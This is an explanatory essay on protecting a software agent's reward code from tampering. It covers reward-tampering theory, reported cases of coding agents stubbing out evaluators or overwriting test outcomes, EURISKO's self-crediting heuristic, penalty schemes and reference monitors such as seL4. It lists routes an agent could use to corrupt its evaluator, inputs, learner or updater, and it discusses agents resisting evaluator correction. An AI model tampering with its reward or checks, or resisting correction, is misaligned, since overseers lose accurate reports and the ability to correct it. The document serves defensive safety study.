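# Privilege separation and secure enclaves for protecting a mind's reward code

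## How a mind's reward code works and how the mind could change it

Many computer programs learn from numerical scores. One piece of software scores what the program did, and another adjusts the program so that it tends to score higher later. Researchers call this reinforcement learning and the score a reward. The code that computes the reward usually sits where the learning program cannot change it. But a program that can edit files on its own computer, including its own source code, may also be able to edit the reward code, and could then get the top score without doing its task.

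Here, a mind is a software agent, conscious or not, that works for reward and may be able to edit parts of itself. Computer security has worked for decades on the related problem of letting a program run on a machine without letting it alter things it shouldn't. Privilege separation divides a program into parts that each hold only the permissions they need. A secure enclave is a region of memory that hardware shields from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Engineers normally use these tools to protect against outsiders or another program that has gone wrong, but reward code needs protection from the program whose behaviour it scores.

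### The reward loop

Suppose a software mind repairs water pumps for a town. Flow meters record how much water goes through each pump. Once a day the evaluator, which consists of code and stored parameters, reads these records and returns a score from 0 to 1. The score goes into a cell of the computer's memory. The learner, a separate procedure, reads the score and changes the mind to make whatever it did on high-scoring days more likely.

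Honest work gets an average reward of 0.6 a day, since parts arrive late and old pumps break again. If the mind rewrote the evaluator to return 1 whatever the records contained, it would get a reward of 1 every day. Over the remaining 10,000 days (a little over 27 years), honest work would total about 6,000 and rewriting the evaluator about 10,000. Whether the mind has any reason to prefer the larger total depends on what it maximises. This section first assumes the worst layout, in which the mind, evaluator and learner are files in one program on one computer, with nothing separating them.

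The town's engineers could write the evaluator by hand, but for many jobs nobody knows how to define a good score. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, propose training the evaluator instead. A reward model learns from people's feedback on what the agent does, and the agent learns from the reward model while the feedback continues. At the pump station, engineers would rate sample days, and training software would fit the evaluator's parameters to their ratings.

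Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, put the loop into symbols. At time $t$ the world is in state $S_t$ and the agent takes action $A_t$. The reward function that actually runs, typically a program on a nearby computer, has parameters $\Theta_t$, and the agent observes the reward $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. The intended reward is $R^*_t = R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, where $\Theta_*$ stands for the parameters that would capture the task people meant. Standard treatments hold the reward function fixed. Here it can change from one step to the next, with probability

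$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t).$$

The mind's action $A_t$ today can change the function that computes its reward tomorrow. After the mind at the pump station rewrites this function, $R_t$ is 1 every day, but $R^*_t$ may be close to 0 if the mind stops repairing anything.

### Where the mind could interfere

Reward tampering means raising reward by interfering with the process that computes or delivers it. Leike and colleagues name four parts of that process an agent might interfere with: the feedback, the observations, the code and the machine register that holds the reward. The learner is a fifth, which their list omits. For the pump mind, the possibilities look like this:

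- Feedback: the mind slips false ratings in among the engineers' own, or doctors the reports they rate from.
- Inputs: it edits the file of flow records before the evaluator reads it.
- Evaluator code and parameters: it replaces the scoring function with a single line that returns 1.
- Memory cell: it lets the evaluator compute 0.6, then writes 1 over the result before the learner picks it up.
- Learner: it changes the update procedure, so that low scores no longer alter its behaviour.

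Many writers call direct attacks on a mind's reward code or its output "wireheading". Everitt and colleagues cite a biological precedent from a 1954 experiment, in which rats pressed a button to send current into their brains' pleasure centre and forgot to eat and sleep.

For a long time, most software examples were thought experiments. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) describes a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and submits a command replacing its utility function, which it uses to rank outcomes, with "return 1". In 2018, Leike and colleagues still called the existing cases "somewhat contrived". Agents that write and run code have since provided clearer examples. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) collects several from tests of coding agents. In one, reported by the evaluation group METR,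 a model replaced the evaluator with a stub that accepted every submission. The paper also describes an attack on SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, in which the submitted code includes a file that overwrites each test's reported outcome. The tests themselves stay correct, so this is the software equivalent of overwriting the memory cell.

An agent can get the same effect by changing the inputs to its reward code. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a coding agent rewrote its own code over many generations, and the researchers scored some versions on how well they avoided hallucinated tool use. The checker relied on special markers in the agent's logs. One version removed the logging of those markers, against instructions, and scored highly without solving the problem. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent, and they found this kind of cheating more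 frequent when the functions were not hidden.

There is less evidence about the learner. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) comes closest. It studies agents that improve by editing their harness, the code that runs a language model, scores it and decides which version to keep. Choosing a version and passing its code and memory to the next round is roughly what the learner does for the pump mind. In one example from the paper, a change contains many harmless edits and two lines that overwrite the recorded accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it.

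Wang and colleagues used a language model to audit published runs of five systems. It flagged at least one bad edit in 18.3% of iterations for the least affected system and 84.6% for the most affected. These figures probably overstate reward tampering, because the definition of a bad edit also covers lapses such as recording the wrong source for a result. On a test set, the auditor caught only 74.9% of planted bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. More worryingly, in the two systems with long runs, some bad edits from the first ten iterations were still active in the final best agent, 80 to 100 iterations later.

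### Tampering and gaming

A mind can also leave the reward process unchanged and exploit a flaw in what that process rewards. Leike and colleagues call this reward gaming. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) retells the case of an agent in a boat-racing game that earned high reward by circling in a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets. It lost every race, and it never touched the scoring code. The paper also imagines a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, and treats both cases as the same problem, in which observed reward differs from true reward.

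Security designers need to separate gaming from tampering because the remedies differ. They have to improve the evaluator to counter gaming, but a more accurate evaluator does little against tampering if the mind can replace it. To counter tampering, Leike and colleagues suggest strengthening the software and hardware around the evaluator, along with the feedback that trains it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of tasks for agents that use tools, identifies tampering by the agent's behaviour. It counts editing a verifier or writing to a protected path as tampering, and puts hard-coding the answers to visible tests in a separate category.

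Behaviour alone does not always show whether a mind has gamed a badly chosen reward or tampered with an input. Suppose the pump mind repeatedly pipes the same water past a meter. If the engineers chose flow at the meter itself as their measure of success, the mind gamed a bad measure. If they were relying on the meter to measure how much water reached the town, the mind corrupted an input. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering relative to conditions that the user assumes will hold.

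One example is a grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Special squares set how much reward each object earns, and a visit to the user resets those values to the right ones. To avoid tampering, the agent must stay off the special squares and not walk around the user. An agent that walks around the user has therefore tampered without changing the reward code, so a lock on that code would not catch it.

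### EURISKO

The problem occurred in practice in the early 1980s, in a program called EURISKO. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University conceived it in 1976 as the successor to AM, a program that searched for mathematical concepts by modifying short pieces of code, guided by heuristics, or rules of thumb about what was worth trying. AM stopped making progress because it could not find new heuristics, so Lenat intended EURISKO to discover those as well.

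*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program of the same name that stored each concept as a unit, a record with named slots. One slot named the unit's creator, and another, Worth, rated how useful the unit had proved on a scale from 0 to 1000. Other things being equal, the program ran rules of higher Worth first. These rules, called heuristics, were also units, as was the control loop that picked the next task, so one rule could inspect, modify or create another. The design worked with a good deal of help from Lenat, and EURISKO's fleets won the national tournament of Traveller, a war game about designing spaceships on a budget, in 1981 and 1982.

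H59, one of the first heuristics that Lenat's program Eurisko synthesised, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not at first understand why it did so well. After monitoring it carefully, he found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 listed itself as one of the discoverers. A journalist's account, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), differs slightly on how the rule got credit for discoveries to which it had contributed nothing. In that version, it searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and inserted its name in their "My Creator" slots.

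*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes some of EURISKO's heuristics as parasites that captured the criterion used to score them. That seems a little strong for H59. According to Lenat's account, the crediting mechanism ran as he had written it, and H59 tampered with the mechanism's inputs by falsifying records. This required no planning, because EURISKO produced new rules by modifying old ones and favoured those with high scores, and a rule that gained credit by falsifying records scored very well.

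Lenat settled on a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. He saw that adding a check to reject false claims of authorship would not work, because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code and could edit the check too.

It is hard to know how much this proves, partly because Lenat's account of the episode leaves out what the protected level contained and how the system enforced it. The rules also had little ability to get around the protection. Elsewhere in the paper, Lenat writes that EURISKO's attempts to modify its own control code always produced bugs, because it had too little knowledge of programming. The rules could also edit only the system's evaluation of them, not Lenat's. He went through the results each morning, deleting rules he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey that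 follows a point Jürgen Schmidhuber made in 1987, holds that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user as an external evaluator.

Luck also played a part. During one experiment, a rule arose for deleting all machine-made heuristics as terrible, and EURISKO happened to pick that rule as one of the first to delete. Anyone who wants the missing details can now look for them in the program's files, which White_Flame reports finding in a Stanford archive in November 2023 in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Another enthusiast has since run the program almost unchanged.

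### Attackers, threat models and trusted parts

Security engineers have standard terms for Lenat's problem. An attacker is anything that might break the protection, so H59 counts as one even though it had no intentions. Data or code has integrity if only those with permission change it. Code can have integrity and still be incorrect, as in the boat race, where the scoring code kept its integrity but rewarded the wrong thing.

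A threat model is a description of what the attacker can do and which components the defender assumes will work. The trusted computing base is everything whose failure would break the protection, including hardware, software and the people who can change them. "Trusted" here means that the protection depends on a component, whether or not the component is trustworthy. Each addition to the base is one more thing that can fail, which is a good reason to keep a protected level like Lenat's small.

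Houlamy and colleagues describe a threat model for tests of coding agents in which the attacker is the agent under test. They assume that the agent may know how the grading works, since published grading material can end up in its training data, and that after it stops, it keeps acting through the code it left behind. They trust the isolation mechanism, the benchmark's authors and their own framework's components, and treat everything the agent touches as hostile.

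Most of this also applies to a first threat model for the pump station. The mind knows how the evaluator works and can run any code it likes under its own account on the station's computer. Only the engineers are allowed to change the evaluator. The defender assumes that the processor, the operating system and the engineers behave as intended, so these belong to the trusted computing base, together with whatever mechanism blocks the mind's writes. The pump mind has 10,000 days to find a mistake in any of them, which is longer than a benchmark run lasts. In the starting layout it doesn't need to find one, because nothing blocks its writes and its account owns the evaluator's file.

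## When a mind has reason to attack its own evaluator

Whether the pump mind would overwrite its evaluator depends on how it compares futures, and above all on whether it judges a future in which its scoring function has changed by the current function or the new one. Defenders need to know this before they choose a protection. Fairly weak protection can be enough to prevent accidents, but a mind that stands to gain by breaking the protection will keep looking for a way to do so.

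### Three ways to judge a changed future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, 2016) uses a model in which every action has two parts. One part acts on the world, and the other chooses the utility function the agent will hold from the next step on, which can always be its current one. The paper compares three agents that value such actions differently.

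Let $u_t$ be the utility function an agent holds at time $t$, and $h_k$ everything that has happened in the world up to step $k$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The three agents give an action these values:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]\\
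Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}$ averages over futures in which the agent's present policy, its rule for choosing actions, makes every later choice. $\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}$ averages over futures in which an agent that has changed itself acts on its changed policy. So the hedonistic agent judges each future step by whatever function it will hold by then. The ignorant and realistic agents both judge by today's function, but the ignorant agent overlooks that changing itself will change what it does, while the realistic agent predicts this correctly.

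Suppose the pump mind's utility function is a copy of the evaluator's scoring rule, applied to the flow records. Without discounting, the three agents would value its options over 10,000 days like this:

| Agent | Honest work | Changing the function to "return 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Ignorant | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Realistic | 6,000 | About 0, if the changed mind stops repairing pumps |

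The paper proves that a hedonistic agent gets the highest possible score, $1/(1-\gamma)$, by switching to a function that always returns 1. After that, nothing it does in the world affects its score, and in the worst case its only remaining goal is to stay switched on.

An ignorant agent has no reason to change itself or to avoid doing so, so it may damage itself by accident. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), quotes Lenat describing something similar in EURISKO. Overnight, the program would change its own rules so that making no errors counted as much as making productive discoveries, and then do nothing until morning because doing nothing produced no errors.

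Only the realistic agent is safe. If its first policy is the best by the realistic measure, every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are equally good by the original function. The proof works step by step. A policy that would act worse after some possible observation has a lower value now, so the agent doesn't switch to it. The agent can still make harmless edits, such as speeding up its code. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) had proved a weaker result for an agent that modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement.

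As the paper concedes, the realistic agent performs well almost by definition, because the paper measures performance by the same function the agent maximises. The proof also assumes that the agent knows what each of its self-modifications would do. Hibbard's version further assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. This last assumption fails at the pump station, where the mind's program is a set of files on a computer that other people and programs use.

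### Scoring the future with today's evaluator

The theorem on the realistic agent's safety covers changes to the agent's utility function but not changes to the outside program that supplies its reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the utility function is the last reward received. A realistic pump mind with that function would correctly foresee that a rewritten evaluator will put a 1 in the memory cell every day, so it would rewrite the evaluator without ever changing its own utility function.

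Everitt and colleagues close this gap with a design they call current-reward-function optimisation, an idea they trace to Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite their own code. A standard agent at time $k$ maximises the sum on the left below. Their agent maximises the one on the right:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The only difference is the subscript on $\Theta$, the evaluator's parameters. Each morning, the pump mind would read the current parameters, simulate the results of each plan, and score every simulated day with those parameters. A plan to rewrite the evaluator leads to simulated days with broken pumps and little flow, which score badly no matter how many 1s the new evaluator would have output.

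If the engineers later change the evaluator, the mind's goals will change too, and its designers have to decide how it plans for that. A mind that takes this effect into account foresees that a changed evaluator would make it act against its present aims, so it tries to keep the evaluator as it is. The alternative is a mind that plans as if the evaluator's current parameters will govern all its later choices.

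The two versions behave differently in the rocks-and-diamonds grid world, where the evaluator at first wrongly rewards rocks and a visit to the user corrects it. A standard agent uses the special squares to make both objects earn reward, then collects both. The version that plans for changes to the evaluator avoids both the user and the squares, and gathers rocks. The version that ignores such changes has no reason to touch the squares and does not go out of its way to avoid the user, so it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

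A mind that defends its evaluator against everyone isn't quite what the pump engineers want, since it would also resist their attempts to correct a badly calibrated evaluator. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice open. It depends on whether protecting the evaluator from accidents matters more than letting users change it.

They also set out three assumptions. The evaluator must be private, meaning its contents affect the world only through the agent's actions. It must carry no information about how the world will develop. And it must score states of the world, with no term for its own contents. The version that ignores changes does not need the second assumption.

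Privacy looks least certain at the pump station. If the engineers read the evaluator's file to decide how closely to watch the mind, a mind that wants less supervision has a reason to edit the file, even if it doesn't care about the rewards. Everitt and colleagues give a related example of an agent that changes its reward function to convince others it will cooperate.

### Checking each lesson before learning it

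Current-reward-function optimisation is a way to design a planner, but many learners don't plan and just strengthen whatever came before a high reward. If the evaluator once returned 1 by mistake, such a learner would train on that 1 and make the mind more likely to repeat whatever had caused it.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that treats each new piece of experience as a proposed change to the agent. The method keeps a reward model, trained on past rewards, and an estimate of long-run value. When a received reward differs enough from the reward model's prediction, the method makes two copies of the agent. One copy trains for a while on the old experience alone, and the other trains on the old experience plus the new item. The method then scores both copies with the current reward model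 and value estimate, which are held fixed, and admits the new item only if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

Suppose the pump mind corrupts a log file, and the evaluator crashes and returns 1 on a day when the reward model predicted 0.1. The copy trained on this day then crashes the evaluator more often and repairs pumps less. The frozen reward model gives those simulated days low scores, so the method discards the experience.

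Opryshko and colleagues tested this in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, each with a planted source of false reward. The ordinary learners pursued the false reward. Learners with the check did about as well on the real task as agents trained on the true reward. A shortened check, which compared the agent before and after a single training step, was unreliable. The agent's behaviour shifted only after its value estimate already rated the false reward more highly, so the estimate scored the change as an improvement.

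The method needs some early experience free of tampering, without which the check made no difference. It also cannot reject a bad habit that the reward model already rewards, so it could fail in the boat race if the model had learned to reward the targets. A simpler method, freezing the reward model after the clean early training and using no check, did surprisingly well. It matched the true-reward agents in five of the seven tasks, but in one of the other two it led to reward hacking and a sharp fall in true performance.

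None of these agents could edit the check, as the pump mind could in the starting layout.

### Would a capable mind refuse?

Some researchers expect capable minds to protect their own scoring functions without any special design. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their ways of measuring utility from corruption. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Omohundro imagines a machine that aims to win as many games of chess as possible and keeps count in a memory cell. It could increase the count directly. But it would predict from its model of the world that its future self would then spend its time adding to the counter and win no games, so it would work to prevent this.

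Daniel Dewey made a similar case in 2011 and extended it to sensors. An agent that tampered with its sensors would know from its own history that it had done so, and a well-designed utility function would then stop relying on the readings. In one of Hibbard's small examples, an agent earns a point whenever its action matches the next value of a variable that it can observe in the world, and it has a switch that replaces its observations with values the agent chooses. It leaves the switch off because it needs accurate observations to score well. It can expect 0.875 points a step that way, but only 0.5 if it turns the switch on and has to guess.

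These arguments all depend on what the function refers to. Omohundro's machine is safe if its model correctly represents "games of chess" and "winning". If its function refers to the counter instead, the same foresight leads it to increase the counter.

Yampolskiy accepts that a mind with perfect foresight would refuse to change its reward function, but thinks that no real mind can have such foresight. Even a mind that judged the consequences of such changes correctly 99% of the time, which is far beyond human ability, would still make mistakes, and a superintelligent machine might make trillions of decisions a second. He concludes that it would go astray as soon as it started running.

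That conclusion is hasty, because few of those trillions of decisions would concern the reward function, and a wrong judgement need not lead to a bad edit. A mind that changes its reward function only on very strong evidence will mostly err by rejecting good edits. Schmidhuber's self-rewriting program goes further by requiring a proof that a change is useful by the program's current standard.

Still, mistakes of this kind are hard to undo, because a bad edit changes the standard the mind would use to judge later edits. If the pump mind considers one edit a day for 10,000 days, and its errors are independent, it needs an error rate of about one in a million per edit to keep the total risk below 1%. Opryshko and colleagues' method has a milder form of the same problem. They prove that if the agent's estimates are never off by more than $\epsilon$, admitting a harmful experience can lower true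 performance by at most $2\epsilon$. But the guarantee covers one experience at a time, and a long-lived mind would admit many.

### Minds that don't seek reward

Both sides of that dispute assume a mind that maximises an explicit function. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that training a mind with reward need not make it want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses to get reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward, and he doubts that training usually produces one. His argument concerns learners that adjust a policy directly according to the rewards it receives.

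In such a learner, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at that moment are about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those. Later the robot works out that the button causes the strengthening, and considers pressing it. Pressing would make it more likely to press again, but nothing in its training has made it care about that. If it wants the rubbish put away, it can also foresee that pressing the button would lead it to stop doing that, which gives it a reason not to press.

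Turner argues that the theorems guaranteeing a learner ends up with the policy that earns the most reward apply only if the learner tries everything, which no sensible real-world agent does. He adds that selecting for high reward equally selects for whatever goes along with reward in training, such as reaching the goal. He compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their aim.

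The case is weaker for a mind built on a language model, which is trained on text about reward before it receives any. Later training can then strengthen its thoughts about reward from the start. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not analysed this kind of training. A policy trained this way may also learn to plan, and it could plan to get reward.

His argument doesn't make locks unnecessary. If a young agent hits the button by chance, the learner will strengthen the habit, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it does. EURISKO's H59 got its high score without any motive. A mind that doesn't want reward could also attack the reward code for other reasons. Turner quotes Quintin Pope, who expects that an agent would want control of the button to stop anyone changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. A pump mind that had come to value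 high flow might block the learner when the engineers started to penalise leaks.

### The price of an attempt

For a mind that does maximise the reward it will receive, the temptation has a price. Tampering gains the pump mind 0.4 a day for 10,000 days, or 4,000. If a failed attempt costs it $C$ and an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, trying pays when

$$4{,}000\,p > C(1-p), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{C}{4{,}000+C}.$$

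If the mind loses 40 units of reward when it fails, about 67 days of honest reward, an attempt raises its expected reward when the chance of success is above roughly 1%. If it loses 400, the chance must be above about 9%. These thresholds assume that the engineers notice every failure. If they notice one in ten, the expected loss from a penalty of 400 is 40, and the threshold drops back to about 1%.

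Larger penalties soon reach a limit because the evaluator never returns less than 0. At most, the engineers can give the mind 0 from then on. The mind then loses 6,000, which raises the threshold to 60%. If it rates its chance of success above that, no penalty on this scale will deter it.

The gain from an attack also depends on the mind's time horizon. With a discount of 1% a day, the gain shrinks from 4,000 to about 40, and a penalty of 40 deters any attempt with less than an even chance of success. But $p$ is the mind's own estimate, so an overconfident mind will attack protections it has almost no chance of breaking, and may do damage in the process.

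Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, bases a defence on this kind of arithmetic. He considers a hypothetical agent with general human-level ability, running on hardware he calls the compute core. A sensor counts the paperclips the agent makes and sends the count to the core, where the reward function reads it from an input register. If the agent overwrote the register, it could enter a number like $10^{10000}$, so even a 1% chance of success would make the attempt very attractive.

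Holtman first caps the reward at $M$ per step, a generous estimate of what honest production could earn. Tampering can then never earn more than a fixed total, $B$. Next he surrounds the sensor and the core with burglar-alarm sensors, and makes any detected breach cost $\beta B$ for each step it lasts:

$$R = \min(M,\ \text{count}) - \beta B \times \text{breach}$$

Here $\text{breach}$ is 1 during a detected breach and 0 otherwise. If $\beta = 200$ and the agent has a plan that is 99% likely to escape detection, the 1% chance of detection gives an expected penalty of $2B$, which is more than the agent could gain by tampering. The pump mind's reward already has a cap, and its $B$ is 10,000. To copy the scheme, the engineers would need an evaluator that can return minus 2 million.

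Very large penalties may also lead the agent to neglect its work and build defences around the zones, which Holtman warns could endanger bystanders. He therefore suggests a honeypot, a third guarded zone containing a button that gives the agent a reward greater than $B$ and shuts it down. Breaching this zone carries a smaller penalty than breaching the others, so an agent that finds an easy way past the alarms should go there first and press the button.

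The shutdown works only if the agent has no reason to disable it beforehand. Holtman removes that reason by having the agent plan in a model world without the shutdown, then take the chosen action in the real world. A mind that could edit its own planner could put the shutdown back into the model. The scheme also depends on sensors that mostly work, secure links from them to the core, and an agent whose model of the world is fairly accurate. Holtman says that errors in the model leave some risk of damage to the core. The agent might also build a second agent without these restraints, and he calls the general problem of stopping such agents unsolved.

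### Betting against the mind's search

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, would object to starting from locks and penalties at all. He argues that a design should not rely on a mind searching for ways past its safeguards and finding none. That would require its builders to have thought of everything a more capable mind could find. Everitt and colleagues hold a similar view. They don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable, and they prefer designs that remove the reason to tamper.

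The usual reply is defence in depth, which means using several protections so that no single failure is fatal. A design that removes the motive is one such protection, but it can fail because it relies on a private evaluator, clean early experience or good foresight. It is also hard to confirm from outside what a trained mind maximises. Access controls can still stop a mind that develops the motive, and a mind without the motive won't look for holes in them. Yudkowsky seems right about which protection to rely on most, but his principle is no reason to leave the evaluator's file writable.

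Extra layers help more when they fail independently. If the pump mind must get past three independent layers, with a 10% chance at each, its overall chance is 0.1%, and an attempt isn't worthwhile even if the mind would lose only 40 by failing. But if all three layers run on the station's one operating system, a single flaw in that system could open them all. The mind's chance would then be close to 10%, enough to make an attempt worthwhile even if it would lose 400 by failing.

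## Reference monitors: checking every write to the reward code

The pump station's starting layout doesn't check what the mind writes. A reference monitor adds that check. It sits between programs and the things they use, and compares every attempt to read, change or run something with a list of what the program is allowed to do.

### Requirements from 1972

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Locked rooms and protected phone lines kept outsiders away, but did not protect against a user with a legitimate account who could write programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) calls this person the malicious user. A mind that shares a computer with its evaluator is in much the same position as this user.

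Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor and set three requirements for the hardware and software that implement it:

- It must always run. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to be as small and tamper-proof as the monitor.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the monitor can switch it off.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

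Honeywell's HIS 635 computer met none of these requirements. A register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with this check suspended. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have helped, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse, and testers had already broken into it several times. Linux, which the pump station might well use, has millions of lines of code.

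Anderson also doubted the value of hiring people to attack a system, because if they fail, its security is still unknown. After a month of failed attacks, the pump engineers would still know little about whether the system could withstand a mind that has 10,000 days to try.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, give a longer list of design principles, several of which apply to reward code. They recommend simple protection mechanisms because normal use doesn't reveal gaps. A hole in the evaluator's protection could go unnoticed for years if the mind never tried it. They also recommend that the monitor list what it allows and refuse everything else. Engineers who forget to list a permission find out when a program stops working, but a prohibition they forgot would give the mind access without anyone noticing.

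Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation extends the checks to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. If the station's computer restarts after a power cut in a repair mode without checks, the mind could change its reward code by waiting for a power cut or causing one. Their principle of open design says that protection must not depend on the attacker's ignorance, which matters here because the mind may have read the evaluator's source code. They would also require two people to approve a change to the reward code, so that one deceived engineer could not make it alone.

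Saltzer and Schroeder are less sure about comparing the effort needed to break a protection with the attacker's resources. The comparison works for guessing passwords, because the guesses can be counted. But most attacks depend on finding a programming error or waiting for a hardware failure, and nobody can estimate well how long that will take. The engineers and the pump mind will therefore both find it hard to estimate the mind's chance of success, which the earlier arithmetic about penalties depended on.

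### An access matrix for the pump station

Anderson's study sets out permissions in an access matrix, a table it takes from work by Graham and Denning. Each row is a subject, meaning a program or user that acts, and each column is an object that it might act on. For the pump station, the reward log holds the daily scores that the learner reads, and the mind's parameters include its code:

| Subject | Reward code | Flow records | Reward log | Mind's parameters |
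|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | Read | Read | Read | Read, write |
| Evaluator | Read, execute | Read | Append | None |
| Learner | None | None | Read | Read, write |
| Software updater | Read, write | None | None | None |

A full table would have more rows and columns, including one for the program that collects readings from the meters and writes the flow records. The mind can read the reward code because a planner that scores future days with today's evaluator needs a copy. The evaluator can add scores to the log but not revise old ones. Page permissions have no append-only setting, so a small logging program would have to own the log and accept new entries.

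Only the updater can write to the reward code, so the mind's best target may be the updater. The mind could try to exploit a bug in it, or persuade the engineers to send it a bad update. The monitor would allow the resulting write because the matrix permits the updater to write to that code.

The matrix also needs protection. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that whether someone can reach a file also depends on whether they can change its permissions, or change who may change them. Here the engineers fix the matrix at startup, and none of the four subjects can alter it. If programs can pass permissions to each other while running, the system needs further rules to limit how access spreads.

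### From instruction to refusal

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. The processor runs the kernel in privileged mode and everything else in user mode, and keeps a record of which mode it is in. Suppose the evaluator is loaded in memory and the mind tries to overwrite its scoring function with "return 1". On a typical 32-bit Arm processor, the attempt goes like this:

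1. The mind, in user mode, runs a store instruction aimed at address 40102A10 (in base 16). Storing a value is not a privileged operation, so the processor starts to carry it out.
2. The address is virtual, and the processor's memory management unit has to translate it into a physical location. The digits 401 select an entry in the page directory, which leads to a page table. The digits 02 select an entry in the page table, which leads to a page of 4,096 bytes. The digits A10 give the position within that page.
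3. The page-table entry also holds permission bits. The kernel set them to read-only for user mode when it gave the mind access to the page.
4. The memory management unit detects a write from user mode to a read-only page and abandons the store, so the evaluator doesn't change. The processor switches to privileged mode and jumps to the kernel's fault handler.
5. The kernel handles the fault. In the kernel that Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe in *seL4*, it sends a message to a pager, a separate program that manages the mind's memory. The pager has no write permission for that page to pass on, so it can leave the mind stopped and alert the engineers.

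The mind can't change the page-table entry that protects the reward code, because the kernel keeps page tables out of the mind's address space. It also can't point the processor to a different page table, because the instruction for that works only in privileged mode. The mind can enter privileged mode by making a system call, but the processor then runs the kernel's code from a fixed entry point, not the mind's code. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar arrangement on simpler hardware, where one register limits which memory a program can use and can be changed only when a privileged-mode bit is on.

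The mind can write to the evaluator's file on disk only by asking the program that manages files. That program checks the request, so it too belongs to the trusted computing base.

The kernel does not run on every memory access because that would be very slow. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes memory-protection hardware as a filter that calls the monitor only when an access might break a rule. A program that corrupts this filter defeats the monitor. The processor caches recent address translations and their permissions in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). If the engineers withdraw a permission and the kernel fails to clear the old entry, the mind may keep its access for a while.

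### What the seL4 proofs establish

All of this depends on the kernel having no exploitable mistakes. seL4 is a microkernel, so it does only a few essential jobs and leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. In 2009, Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof of its functional correctness, which means that its C code always follows their precise specification of how the kernel should respond to every request and fault. The proof holds however user programs behave, even if they are malicious. It rules out crashes and infinite loops in the kernel, as well as attacks that use malformed requests.

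The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the team checked it against its detailed design. The proof exposed another 144. Many were simple typing errors, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or created security holes.

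*seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proved that the specification keeps programs apart, which functional correctness alone does not show. The theorem compares the state of the system before and after each kernel call. A program's calls can change what belongs to the program, but can affect other components only in ways that the access policy permits, such as delivering a message. If every call in a sequence respects the policy, so does the whole sequence, however long it runs. A companion theorem shows that programs cannot use kernel calls to gain more authority than the policy gives them.

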